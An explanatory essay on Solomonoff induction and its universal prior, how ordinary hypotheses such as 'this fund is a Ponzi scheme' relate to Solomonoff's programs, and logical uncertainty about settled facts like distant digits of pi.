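# Ordinary hypotheses, Solomonoff's programs, and uncertainty about what follows from what

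## Solomonoff induction and the question it raises for limited reasoners

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting what comes next in a stream of data. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 in "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference". Its hypotheses are computer programs. Every program that reproduces the data so far contributes a prediction of the next item, and shorter programs get more weight. Nobody can carry out the method in full, because it requires the output of infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything more. Theorists value it as a standard. They prove that its forecasts are very good, then ask how the thinking of a reasoner with limited time and memory relates to it.

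The relation between ordinary hypotheses and Solomonoff's programs is less clear than it looks. In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) has characters dispute whether an investment firm's past payouts are a reason to trust it. The character who stands for good reasoning holds that nobody can settle such a case by counting the bytes of a program, and that it takes knowledge of how people and finance work. A commenter replied that bounded minds cannot run Solomonoff's programs and can only argue about what the programs would output, so the hypotheses these minds entertain, such as that a fund pays old investors with new investors' money, must be a different kind of thing. The commenter knew of no published formal account of what these hypotheses are or how they relate to Solomonoff's. The commenter also claimed that almost all of the uncertainty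 that matters is logical, meaning uncertainty about what follows from what the reasoner already has, such as the output of a given program.

These claims differ considerably in strength. The second is a report of one person's reading, and a single paper could overturn it. The third is a bold claim about quantity. All three depend on the details of Solomonoff's method, which starts from Bayes' rule.

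### Bayes' rule

A Bayesian reasoner begins with a list of rival hypotheses and a credence in each, a number between 0 and 1. The credence before the data come in is the prior. Each hypothesis gives the data some probability, the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1, which yields the posterior, the credence after the data:

posterior of H = (prior of H × likelihood of H) / (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses)

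*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) discusses priors using two hypotheses about a bent coin, that it lands heads one time in three or that it lands heads two times in three. Nothing favours either hypothesis, so each gets a prior of 1/2. Suppose the coin lands heads three times running. The likelihoods are 1/27 and 8/27, so the posteriors are 1/9 and 8/9. The probability of heads on the fourth toss is the average of the probabilities under the two hypotheses, weighted by the posteriors: 1/9 × 1/3 + 8/9 × 2/3 = 17/27, or about 0.63.

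The arithmetic is easy here because the reasoner can work out the likelihood of the three tosses under each hypothesis in a few seconds. The example also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true and that somebody has supplied the list. Bayes' rule doesn't help the reasoner choose the list or the priors. Hutter points out that the usual advice, to keep the list small but large enough to contain the truth, is informal and ambiguous, and that it lies outside the Bayesian framework.

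### The universal prior

Solomonoff proposed using the same list of hypotheses and the same prior for every problem. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the idea to two maxims that seem to conflict. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that agrees with the observations, and William of Ockham advised discarding all but the simplest. Solomonoff keeps all the theories that agree with the observations and gives simpler ones more weight.

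To make "all" and "simple" exact he needed a universal Turing machine. This is a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer: as Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, describes it, the machine takes a code for any other machine, reconstructs that machine and runs it. A program is a string of 0s and 1s on the universal machine's input tape. The observations are a string of bits too; call the string so far x. The universal prior M gives x the value

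M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The forecast that the next bit will be b is the quotient M(xb)/M(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs which print b next.

The factor 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that an input tape filled by tossing a fair coin begins with the program p. For a ten-bit program, that chance is 1/1024. So M(x) is the chance that a universal machine, fed with coin tosses, produces output that begins with x. Only minimal programs are included, to prevent double counting. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* requires that the program not be a continuation of another program that already prints the data. Otherwise the same program could be counted repeatedly, with different unused digits added to its end.

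A toy machine with only four working programs shows the method in motion.

| Program | Code | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | 1/4 | 000000… |
| B | 010 | 1/8 | 010101… |
| C | 0110 | 1/16 | 010010… |
| D | 01110 | 1/32 | 011011… |

All four programs print 0 first, so a first observation of 0 rules out none of them, and M(0) = 15/32. Program A holds 8/15 of that weight and is the only one that prints another 0, so the forecast for a second 0 is 8/15. If a 1 arrives instead, A is permanently ruled out. Programs B and C hold 6/32 of the remaining 7/32 and both print 0 next, so the forecast for 0 is 6/7. If a 0 arrives, D is ruled out and the data are 010. This leaves B with a weight of 1/8 and C with 1/16, so the forecast is 2/3 for a 1, which B prints, and 1/3 for a 0, which C prints. The next observation leaves only one program, so all later forecasts are certain.

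In the toy example, every likelihood is 1 or 0 because a program either reproduces the data or doesn't. Learning consists entirely of eliminating the programs that don't, so B has exactly twice the weight of C as long as both remain.

Programs can still account for chance, because a program can copy its input. Suppose a program of c bits instructs the machine to print whatever comes next on the tape. For any string of n bits, a program of length c + n then prints it and contributes 2^(−c) × 2^(−n) to M, which is a constant times the string's probability under fair coin flips. Other programs do the same for biased coins and for sources with memory. Hutter therefore uses a second form of M, a weighted average of probability distributions in which a distribution μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)). Here K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The two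 forms agree up to a constant factor.

### What the convergence bound guarantees

Suppose that some source μ really does generate the data, giving each next bit a probability in the light of the bits before it, and suppose that a program can compute those probabilities. Compare the forecasts from M with the true probabilities at every step, square the differences, and take the expected value of each under μ. The sum over the whole infinite sequence obeys

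sum of expected squared errors ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

The proof starts from the fact that μ is one term in the weighted average. No term is negative, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every x, and ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, however long x is. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the expected growth of that logarithm at each step is at least twice the expected squared error. The expected squared errors therefore sum to at most half of K(μ) ln 2.

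The total expected squared error is therefore finite, even over infinitely many predictions. If the shortest program for the source has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. The expected squared error can then exceed 0.01, which corresponds to missing the true probability by a tenth, at no more than about 34,700 steps.

Hutter gives a similar bound for sources with no randomness, which can be checked by hand in the toy case. Suppose program C is the true source. A forecast's shortfall is one minus the probability it gave to the bit that actually came next. After the first bit, C holds 2/15 of the weight, so the bound on the total shortfall is ln(15/2), about 2.01. The actual shortfalls are 8/15, 1/7 and 2/3, which sum to about 1.34, and all later shortfalls are zero.

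The bound does not determine when the errors occur. They may come early, or they may come only when the true source changes regime, at a point the data have not yet reached. Hutter describes the bounds for individual moments as weak. Sterkenburg distinguishes universal reliability, which means doing nearly as well as someone who knew the true mechanism, from universal optimality, which means doing nearly as well as any other method on whatever data arrive. The bound above is a guarantee of universal reliability, and it depends on the assumption that the source is computable.

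How much that assumption matters is debatable. A reader of Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021) said the method has a blind spot because it gives probability zero to uncomputable sequences. The reader conceded that every computable method also fails on such sequences, and that the known laws of physics do not seem to contain uncomputable functions. Hutter argues that M outperforms the standard continuous priors of statistics even when the environment is uncomputable. The assumption therefore seems tolerable. The problem for a limited reasoner is that the bound applies to a reasoner who already has the exact value of M at every step, and does not account for the computation needed to get it.

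### Dependence on the machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and so on the choice of universal machine. If c bits are enough to make machine U imitate machine V, then every program for V becomes a program for U that is at most c bits longer. Switching universal machines therefore changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, and the convergence bound still holds with a slightly different value. Hutter considers the constant reasonable in size for natural machines, and gives 100 as an example of a reasonable size.

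A difference of 100 bits becomes negligible in the long run, but it matters a great deal in the short run because it multiplies or divides a program's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. Even one bit matters in the toy case. Swapping the codes of B and C lowers the forecast for a 1 after the data 010 from 2/3 to 1/3, though the programs' outputs and the observations stay the same. Another reader of Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue asked why the method does not then reduce to the choice of compiler. The constant is a good answer when data are unlimited, but not much of one for somebody with a few observations and a decision to make. Appealing to "natural" machines brings back the informal judgement that a universal prior was supposed to replace.

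### Why nobody can compute M

Calculating M(x) exactly requires a complete list of the minimal programs that print x. Some programs will have printed only part of x after a billion steps. They may print the rest later or they may be stuck in a loop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell which for every program (the halting problem).

The toy machine can be given a fifth program, E, with the code 011110 and so a weight of 1/64. E prints 010 and then goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it prints a 1 and then nothing more. Christian Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. With E included, M(010) is 13/64, and the forecast for a 1 is 9/13 if the conjecture is false and 8/13 if it is true. If it is true, the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to only 12/13, because E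 never prints another symbol and its weight counts towards neither. Hutter's mathematics allows for such missing probability. A reasoner with neither a proof nor a counterexample has all the data and the whole text of E, but still does not know the correct forecast. A mathematical argument might settle it before the next symbol appears, but more observations of the sequence would not.

It is possible to creep up on M(x) from below. Run more and more programs for more and more steps, and add a program's weight to the total as soon as it has printed x. The total rises towards M(x) and never passes it. But gjm, a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, notes that the procedure comes with no error bounds, since a shorter program that has produced nothing so far might still turn out to fit the data. The forecast is a quotient of two such totals, so it can drift in either direction. (Versions with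 a cap on running time avoid the difficulty, at the price of a different guarantee.)

A better definition would not have avoided the problem, because any method that learns to predict every computable sequence must be uncomputable. Sterkenburg begins his study from the argument for this, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam directed against an earlier programme of inductive logic. For any computable prediction method, we can build a sequence by computing the method's forecast at each step and writing down the bit to which it gives the lower probability. This sequence is computable, but the method never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, so it never learns to predict the sequence. Solomonoff accepted that his method was uncomputable, but wrote, in a remark that Hutter quotes, that his theory could still serve as "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems".

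One speaker in Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an earlier posting of Yudkowsky's dialogue, uses the history of chess to argue that a gold standard can be useful even if no one can apply it. Claude Shannon could see how a large enough computer would play perfect chess long before any computer played it well, and people who know how to solve a problem with unlimited resources at least understand what kind of work they are trying to do. The commenter gjm thinks the analogy is too favorable to Solomonoff's method, which needs an infinite amount of computation. Perfect chess needs an absurdly large but finite amount, and Shannon also described a less demanding method that machines of his time could partly carry out.

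Another reader, John Maxwell, raised a doubt that seems more damaging. With unlimited computing power, one could sort a list by trying every possible order until one came out right. This procedure is correct and fully defines the task, but it is unlike any sorting method people use, and studying it would teach someone very little about the steps or intermediate objects of a good one. Solomonoff induction may likewise define good prediction and still be a poor guide to the hypotheses a limited reasoner uses to predict.

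## What a program says and what an ordinary hypothesis says

Someone deciding whether to invest their savings with a manager considers whether he is a crook or is good at picking shares, rather than thinking about programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue about an investment firm is about such a decision, and the case is simple enough to work through with numbers.

### Two hypotheses about a fund

Bernie Bankman manages a firm called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated. Its spokesperson relies on one fact, that everyone who invested got back 144% of their money two years later. A character called the Epistemologist points out that this holds only for investors who withdrew, and offers two explanations. Bankman may be a good investor who multiplies the money by 1.2 every year (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44) and honestly pays it out. Or he may be running a Ponzi scheme, attracting more deposits each year and using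 some of them to pay earlier investors who want their money back. The spokesperson asks why a greedy man wouldn't keep everything. The Epistemologist answers that satisfied investors attract new ones, and that Bankman probably also wants to keep his friends and his position in society.

Both hypotheses fit the payments so far, but the Ponzi hypothesis is much vaguer about the future. If Bankman is a good investor who will go on as before, people who invest today will receive 144% in two years. If he runs a Ponzi scheme, the payments will probably stop at some point, but the hypothesis doesn't specify when.

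The date of a Ponzi scheme's collapse depends on deposits and withdrawals, and "Bankman runs a Ponzi scheme" doesn't specify either. Suppose, for example, that depositors put in 100 a year in total, that all of them withdraw 144% of their deposit after two years, and that Bankman neither earns nor steals anything. The fund has 200 in hand when the first withdrawals fall due. It then takes in 100 and pays out 144 each year, so it pays in full four times and fails at the fifth. If deposits grow by 20% a year instead, new money exactly covers the withdrawals and the fund never fails. If deposits stay at 100 but half the investors leave their money in, the fund takes in 100 and pays out 72, so its cash grows.

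The spokesperson calls the hypothesis that Bankman runs a Ponzi scheme unfalsifiable. The Epistemologist replies that if a coin is fair, the next toss has a 50% chance of refuting the theory that it always lands heads, while the theory that it is fair survives either result. Yet nobody concludes from this that coins found in the street always land heads. Bayes' rule also shows that evidence can count against the vaguer hypothesis. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that Bankman runs a Ponzi scheme, and thinks that such a scheme has a 50% chance of collapsing within two years and that an honest fund would certainly keep paying. If the fund pays again after two years, their credence falls to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

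### Why counting bytes does not decide the case

The past payouts don't favour either hypothesis, so the choice between them depends on their priors. If the list of payouts were the only data, Solomonoff's method would favour a short program that prints 1.44 over and over, and the Epistemologist agrees that a reasoner should then expect 1.44 again. Physicists reason this way about the mass of the electron. They have found the same value for a century, and they know of no smaller parts of the electron or other observations that would give them reason to expect a change.

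The investor, however, has a lifetime of other observations, of people, money and promises. A program in Solomonoff's sense has to reproduce all of them, so it already contains whatever gives rise to people and banks. Nobody can count how many more bits it takes to get a dishonest manager out of such a program than an honest one who earns 20% every year. The count would also vary with the choice of universal machine, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out. But an investor can ask how common each kind of manager is and how hard it is to earn 20% a year reliably. (The Epistemologist thinks it is amazingly hard.) These are questions about finance and human nature, and the investor's judgment depends entirely on the answers.

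Length seems to help in some cases. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) discusses two hypotheses from the philosopher Nelson Goodman: that all emeralds are green, and that emeralds found until 2020 are green and later ones blue. In most programming languages, specifying the date takes extra bits, and nothing else anyone knows about emeralds supports a change in that year. A collapse of the fund, by contrast, needs no added clause, because the process that produced the early payments also produces the failure, as the made-up figures showed. Yudkowsky's character allows that an appeal to simplicity can settle some disputes, but thinks there are few such disputes.

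A more practical investor might skip the theory and go by track record, since most people who have offered deals this good were swindlers. This is sensible and gives the same answer, but it means generalising from "people who offer such deals", where the spokesperson generalises from "people who invested with Bankman", and the payouts don't determine which class to use. Even the dialogue's Scientist, who has some sympathy for the spokesperson, doesn't expect the 20% returns to continue after a nuclear war, because of what he knows about physics. The Epistemologist trusts a comparison class only when there is a single defensible one and the new case is as similar to the old cases as they are to each other.

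### How the two kinds of hypothesis differ

Solomonoff's method requires every hypothesis to cover everything the reasoner will ever observe. The researcher Richard Ngo compares this to watching the world through a screen with a fixed frame rate and having to predict every pixel of every frame. A black-and-white screen with a million pixels and 25 frames a second would require predicting 25 million bits a second. Ordinary hypotheses predict far less. "There are no black swans" doesn't determine even one frame, and "Bankman runs a Ponzi scheme" leaves open the weather, the next election and the date the scheme collapses. Good scientific hypotheses also leave things open. Physicists trust the law of conservation of energy about as much as anything they believe. But nobody can derive the half-life of tritium from it, to use an example from an online discussion of scientific method.

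Giving no probability for the next bit is different from predicting that it is random. A program that treats each bit as a fair coin toss gives each value a probability of one half, so a long run of 1s counts heavily against it. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the difference with a bent coin. "Heads 70% of the time" is a complete hypothesis because it gives a probability to every possible record of tosses. "Heads somewhere between 50% and 75% of the time" is only a partial hypothesis, as is "all ravens are black".

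Rathmanner and Hutter also require the hypotheses to be mutually exclusive, with priors that add up to 1. Their everyday example is an apartment block surrounded by police cars and an ambulance, which might mean a break-in, a murder or a drug bust. Even these hypotheses are not mutually exclusive, because a burglar can kill someone. The hypotheses about the fund can overlap too. The Epistemologist says that many Ponzi schemes begin as an honest plan, and that the manager starts paying old investors with new money only after the plan fails. So "he set out to invest honestly" and "he runs a Ponzi scheme" can both be true of one man, and a reasonable person's credences in them can add up to more than 1.

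Overlap also makes it impossible to apply the length rule to sentences. Suppose X and Y are independent statements that each take 10 bits to write down, so each gets a prior of 1/1024. By the laws of probability, "X or Y" should get slightly less than 2/1024. But it takes at least 20 bits to write down, so the length rule gives it at most about one in a million, far less than either statement alone. The contradiction disappears if the rule applies only to programs. *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* accepts a joint hypothesis of F and G, meaning a program that does what both do, but says "F or G" makes no sense, since no sequence of numbers is "the primes or the squares". Even the joint program is useful only if F and G each leave something unspecified, because two complete programs either print the same thing or contradict each other.

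It is also odd to call a program true, because a program is a list of instructions, such as "add one to register A", and an instruction isn't true or false. Descriptive names in the source code don't help, since a programmer could replace them all with gibberish without changing the output. Physics has a similar gap between symbols and meaning, in that F = ma and P = IV have the same mathematical form, and students have to learn separately that one is about force and the other about electrical power. The most natural reading of "this program has probability p" is that the reasoner's observations will match the program's output with probability p. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* therefore warns against treating the method as a truth machine that takes a statement and answers yes or no. The method takes in data, and a question such as "Is Bankman a crook?" is not data, so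 there is nowhere to enter it.

A single wrong bit also rules out a deterministic program for good, whereas a payment of 143.8% after a bank charge doesn't refute the belief that the fund pays 144%. Solomonoff's method can allow for such errors because its hypotheses can equally well be probability distributions. For example, a program can combine a rule that holds 99% of the time with a list of the exceptions, which takes about 81 bits for every 1,000 observations. But the program must specify exactly how often errors occur, and "roughly 144%" doesn't.

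A program also has a definite likelihood, which anyone with enough time can find by running it, provided it doesn't get stuck. Rathmanner and Hutter note that the likelihood of a partial hypothesis is undefined, because the hypothesis covers a whole set of distributions. The probability that the bent coin lands heads three times in a row is 0.125 if it lands heads half the time, and 0.42 if it does so three-quarters of the time. The hypothesis "somewhere between 50% and 75%" gives no single probability until somebody decides how much weight each value in the range deserves. Equal weights give about 0.25. For the fund, there is no formula to average over, so an investor has to guess how a swindler in Bankman's position would behave.

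Finally, Solomonoff's list of hypotheses is complete before the first observation. People often come up with a hypothesis because of the data. An investor who had never heard of a Ponzi scheme, for example, might think of the idea only after wondering how anyone could pay 20% so regularly. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* acknowledges that a strict Bayesian has to choose the class of hypotheses before seeing the data, which scientists seldom do. It lists the resulting puzzle, how old evidence can support a new hypothesis, among the problems of induction. The orthodox answer is to redo every past calculation as if the new hypothesis had been there from the start. Martins (2017), in *Don't choose theories*, endorses this answer but admits that it is usually impossible to carry out.

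### Ordinary hypotheses as sets of programs

A defender of Solomonoff can reply that an ordinary hypothesis is not a single program. It is the set of all the programs in which the hypothesis is true, and its prior is their combined weight:

prior of H = (the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs p in which H is true) / (the same sum over all programs)

The toy machine has four programs. A prints only 0s, while B, C and D repeat 01, 010 and 011 respectively. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. H is the hypothesis that 0s outnumber 1s in the long run, which is true in A and C. K is the hypothesis that the sequence repeats every three symbols, which is true in A, C and D. The prior of H is 10/15 and the prior of K is 11/15. These priors can consistently add up to more than 1 because H and K are both true in A and C.

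Now suppose the first two observations are 0 and 1. This eliminates A, and the credence in H falls from 2/3 to 2/7. The likelihood of H is 1/5, because C, the only member of H to survive, had a fifth of H's weight. The credence in "H or K" is the combined share of C and D, which is 3/7, and we can calculate it without knowing how many bits it would take to write "H or K" down.

Martins describes the relation between real theories and programs in similar terms. A theory that involves chance corresponds to a huge number of programs, one for each way of generating the random numbers. A deterministic theory does too, because measurements contain errors and a program that reproduces the data must also reproduce the errors. The same calculation can also be written in many ways. Most of these programs fail to match the data even when the theory is right. A theory that concentrates its predictions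 near the observed values keeps more of its programs than a vague one does, and so has more influence on the forecast. This published account partly answers the commenter who knew of none, although Martins gives it in words and not as a formal theory.

The reply works on the toy machine because anyone can look at the four outputs and see which hypotheses are true of them. But a program that reproduces everything one investor has ever seen and heard, perhaps by simulating physics, has no variable named "honesty". To find out whether the program contains a Ponzi scheme, somebody would have to find the people among its memory states, then the money, then the promises and the false accounts. They would already need to know what a Ponzi scheme is and be able to recognise one in an unfamiliar kind of description of the world. Using the formula for the prior therefore requires an understanding of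 the ordinary hypothesis, which the formula was supposed to provide.

There may be no right answer about whether some programs fit an ordinary hypothesis, such as that a fund is a Ponzi scheme. A program could print the investor's observations from a stored list and contain nothing that resembles a manager. Martins points out that a single program can correspond to several theories if it computes only the final equations they share. And people will disagree about whether a fund was a Ponzi scheme if it covered a tenth of its withdrawals with new deposits during one bad month.

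Even if somebody settled what counts, there would still be no general way to sort the programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To adapt the proof to the fund, let the property be that the output eventually records a collapse. Take any program q, and write a new program that prints all the data so far, runs q without printing its output, and then prints the record of a collapse if q ever finishes. The new program has the property exactly when q finishes, so a procedure that could always detect the property would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Considering only programs that fit the data doesn't help, because the new program fits them by design. For example, if q searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, deciding whether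 the new program belongs in the set "the fund collapses" would settle the conjecture.

Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, not how, so it doesn't directly cover a fraud that never shows up in the output. A similar argument works for most definitions of such a fraud, since the program may or may not ever reach the state in question. Many individual programs may still be easy to classify, and anyone can find out whether a collapse appears within the first billion steps by running the program for that long. The theorem wouldn't limit an ideal reasoner, who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but that reasoner would still have to decide what counts as a Ponzi scheme. The problem of interpretation therefore seems deeper. A person would run into a practical obstacle long before Rice's theorem mattered, because running even one such program would take too much computation.

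The reply still explains why a vague hypothesis can be more probable than a specific one, although neither is a program. Every program in which the scheme collapses in its third year is also one in which there is a scheme, so the vaguer hypothesis can't have less weight. The reply also helps with a problem that *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* discusses, which is how anyone can confirm a universal claim such as "all the balls in this urn are black". If a reasoner spreads credence evenly over every possible proportion of black balls, the proportion of exactly 100% gets a prior of zero, and no number of black balls can raise it. In Solomonoff's method, some program prints "black" forever, so the claim starts with a positive weight. Finally, the reply defines what an investor's guess about Bankman estimates, namely the share of surviving weight held by programs in which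 Bankman is a crook, though it doesn't help the investor make that guess.

### Whether programs explain anything

Some critics object that a program can predict without explaining. The physicist David Deutsch imagines an oracle that gives the result of any experiment described to it. Scientists with this oracle would still want to understand why the results came out as they did. The program with the most weight might similarly be a simulation of the whole world that is as hard to understand as the world itself. Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee truth. Ptolemaic astronomers could match the planets' observed positions more and more closely by adding epicycles, or circles on circles, even though these circles don't exist.

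Critics also ask what the weights are probabilities of. They argue that all the programs that fit the data predict equally well, so a preference for shorter ones must be about truth rather than prediction, and nobody has shown that shorter programs are truer. This argument works only for programs whose outputs agree forever. Other programs agree about the past but differ about the future, as B and C do after 010, so the weights do affect the forecasts.

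One defence accepts that the method only predicts. Rathmanner and Hutter treat science as a tool for prediction, and say that a hypothesis needs no meaningful mechanism behind it as long as it gives a probability to every observation. Sterkenburg (2026), in the chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, shows how to treat the hypotheses as a pool of forecasters whose advice the method combines. The standard score is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If a forecaster starts with weight w, the combined forecast gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the forecaster gives it, as in the proof of the convergence bound. The combined forecast's total log loss therefore exceeds the forecaster's by at most −log₂ w bits. For a weight of 1/1024 the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence and whatever it contains.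 None of the forecasters has to be a true description of anything. This is a good answer to the question about the weights, but it has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know about Bankman, since a large weight then means only that a program is a useful forecaster.

A bolder defence is that explanations lie in what the successful programs have in common. Many programs consist of laws plus starting conditions, so it makes sense to add up the weights of all the programs that share the same laws. If two sets of laws start with equal weight, and the data eliminate 99% of it for the first and 99.99% for the second, the first is then 100 times more probable. On this view a short program has to capture real regularities, because a bad explanation such as "the gods did it" predicts the data only if somebody adds all the data to it, which makes it long. This answers the complaint about bad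 explanations fairly well, but it helps less with rival explanations that lead to the same equations. Martins discusses string theory, which current experiments can't distinguish from the standard model of particle physics, and concludes that physicists should keep both. He treats theoretical arguments for string theory as considerations about its prior and as useful shortcuts for limited beings, not as evidence that changes its probability.

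Solomonoff induction doesn't settle the old dispute over whether science should aim at truth beyond prediction. But explanations also have a practical use for bounded reasoners. To find out what would happen if all the investors withdrew tomorrow, an ideal reasoner could change a simulation and run it. A person can instead use the hypothesis that Bankman pays old investors with new money, which is useful because so many of its consequences are easy to find. They can get the answer from it in a minute, and can also work out that an auditor should look for trades that never took place.

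### Six requirements for a formal account

Anyone who wants a mathematical theory of ordinary hypotheses can use the fund to check whether a proposed theory is adequate. The theory should meet six requirements.

1. **It allows silence.** The Ponzi hypothesis loses nothing by failing to predict the weather. It also earns nothing for the days on which it made no prediction.
2. **It allows overlap.** A reasoner can believe both that Bankman began honestly and that he now runs a Ponzi scheme, without dividing a fixed amount of credence between the two.
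3. **It fits the available computation.** Each step has to be one that the reasoner can finish before the decision is due, which rules out summing the weights of infinitely many programs.
4. **It lets consequences be discovered later.** An investor may consider the Ponzi hypothesis for months before working out that the fund needs deposits to grow by 20% a year. The theory should describe how that discovery ought to change the investor's credences, though no new data have come in.
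5. **It lets new hypotheses enter and be credited.** Someone who thinks of the scheme only after years of payouts should be able to count those payouts as evidence, with some safeguard against hypotheses tailored to fit them.
6. **It states its relation to Solomonoff's ideal.** This could be a proof that its forecasts approach those of the universal prior as computation increases, or a bound on how much worse they are, or a reason why a limited reasoner should aim at something else.

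## Logical uncertainty and the assumption of logical omniscience

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that a person's knowledge already fixes. Suppose an investor knows exactly how the fraud at Bernie Bankman's fund works, and learns how much new money will reach the fund in each of the next ten years and how much its investors will withdraw. The year in which the cash runs out follows from these figures, but she won't know which year it is until she does the sums. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, suggest thinking of this as uncertainty about computations. Empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how many people will invest next year, would remain however long she thought about the evidence she has.

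### A digit, a coin and a program

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks readers for the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 0.1. Yet nothing about the digit is random. Mathematicians couldn't even cite a theorem that the ten digits turn up equally often in pi in the long run, because at the time of Yuan's post nobody had proved one. (Such a theorem would say nothing about one particular digit anyway.)

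Suppose someone has tossed a coin and put a cup over it. The result is as settled as the digit of pi, and a reasonable person gives heads a credence of 0.5. Bloom and Demski point out that the air currents and the movements of the hand had already determined which way the coin would land, so chance doesn't distinguish the coin from the digit. The difference is that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would know the digit at once but still give heads 0.5, because no amount of thought reveals which side of the coin is up.

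Suppose a program starts with the number 27. If the number is even, the program halves it, and if the number is odd, the program multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. It repeats this until it reaches 1, then prints the number of steps. Someone who has just read these instructions knows everything that determines the output, but can't yet tell whether it is odd or even. They can work out with pencil and paper that it is 111. The instructions of a program that runs for a thousand years also determine its output, but nobody can wait for the answer. If the reader doesn't know the starting number, they also have empirical uncertainty, which working through the steps won't remove.

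People often settle logical questions by observation. They look up a digit in a table or run a program on a laptop, trusting that the table was printed correctly or that the laptop worked properly. The uncertainty was still logical, because thought alone could have removed it.

Some uncertainty that looks logical is actually about language, and a dictionary would do more to resolve it than a proof. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), imagines walking around comfortably in a T-shirt and saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The speaker knows how warm it is and is unsure only about the Fahrenheit scale. Similarly, someone who isn't sure whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces may just not know what the word means.

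### How the axioms of probability lead to omniscience

Yuan lists three rules that make a set of credences coherent. A trivially true sentence gets credence 1, logically equivalent sentences get the same credence, and the credence in A equals the credence in "A and B" plus the credence in "A and not B".

Suppose that A entails B. Then A is equivalent to "A and B", because B adds nothing to A. The rules therefore give

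credence in B = credence in "A and B" + credence in "B and not A" ≥ credence in "A and B" = credence in A.

Nobody can coherently be more confident in a claim than in one of its consequences. A theorem of logic must get credence 1, however long its proof, because it is equivalent to a trivial truth. Together these requirements amount to logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner is certain of every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs.

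Suppose the 10^100th digit of pi is 7. The axioms of arithmetic then entail that it is 7, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must give 7 a credence of 1 and the other nine digits a credence of 0. Giving each digit a credence of 0.1 conflicts with certainty about the axioms, even though the ten credences add up to 1. To give 7 a credence of only 0.1 and stay coherent, a reasoner would have to lower their credence in the axioms to 0.1 or less, which is an absurd response to not knowing a digit.

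Coherent reasoners can still be unsure about some mathematics. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that coherent credences amount to a probability distribution over models of the axioms. A model is a structure in which all the axioms are true. The usual axioms for whole numbers have many different models, so a coherent reasoner can be unsure about a sentence that is true in some models and false in others. But any statement with a proof, such as the correct statement about a digit of pi, is true in every model, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of it.

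It is hard to fix this by making a few exceptions. In logic a contradiction entails everything, and a false statement about a digit contradicts the axioms. Bloom and Demski use this in a puzzle about someone who gives credence 0.5 to each answer when asked whether a distant digit is odd. One of the answers is false and so entails that the person will win a billion dollars. The rule about consequences then requires their credence in winning to be at least 0.5, which makes the prospect worth at least 500 million dollars, and nobody should accept that. If a reasoner is to give a false mathematical statement any credence, the rule can't apply to entailments the reasoner hasn't discovered.

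The usual defence of the rules is the Dutch book argument, which is about bets. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 thinks it fair to sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. Since the digit is 7 in every logically possible situation, the seller is certain to lose 90 cents. A reasoner whose credences lead to a certain loss seems to be making a mistake. But the buyer must have computed the digit to exploit the seller deliberately.

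### Good and bad credences about settled facts

Even if every credence strictly between 0 and 1 about a digit of pi is incoherent, some are better than others. Among the first thousand decimal places of pi, 7 occurs 95 times. Suppose one forecaster gives every digit a credence of 0.1 at each place, and another gives 7 a credence of 0.91 and each other digit 0.01. Over these places, the first has an average log loss of 3.3 bits per digit and the second about 6.0, so the first is a much better forecaster.

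Mathematicians also have finer-grained credences. By the prime number theorem, a number close to N has a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, and Yuan recommends this as the credence before any divisors have been tried. For a hundred-digit number, it is about 1/230. If the number is found not to be divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the credence should rise to about 1/61. If it is then found to be divisible by 7, the credence should fall to 0. These changes all come from reasoning about a number that the mathematician knew in full from the start.

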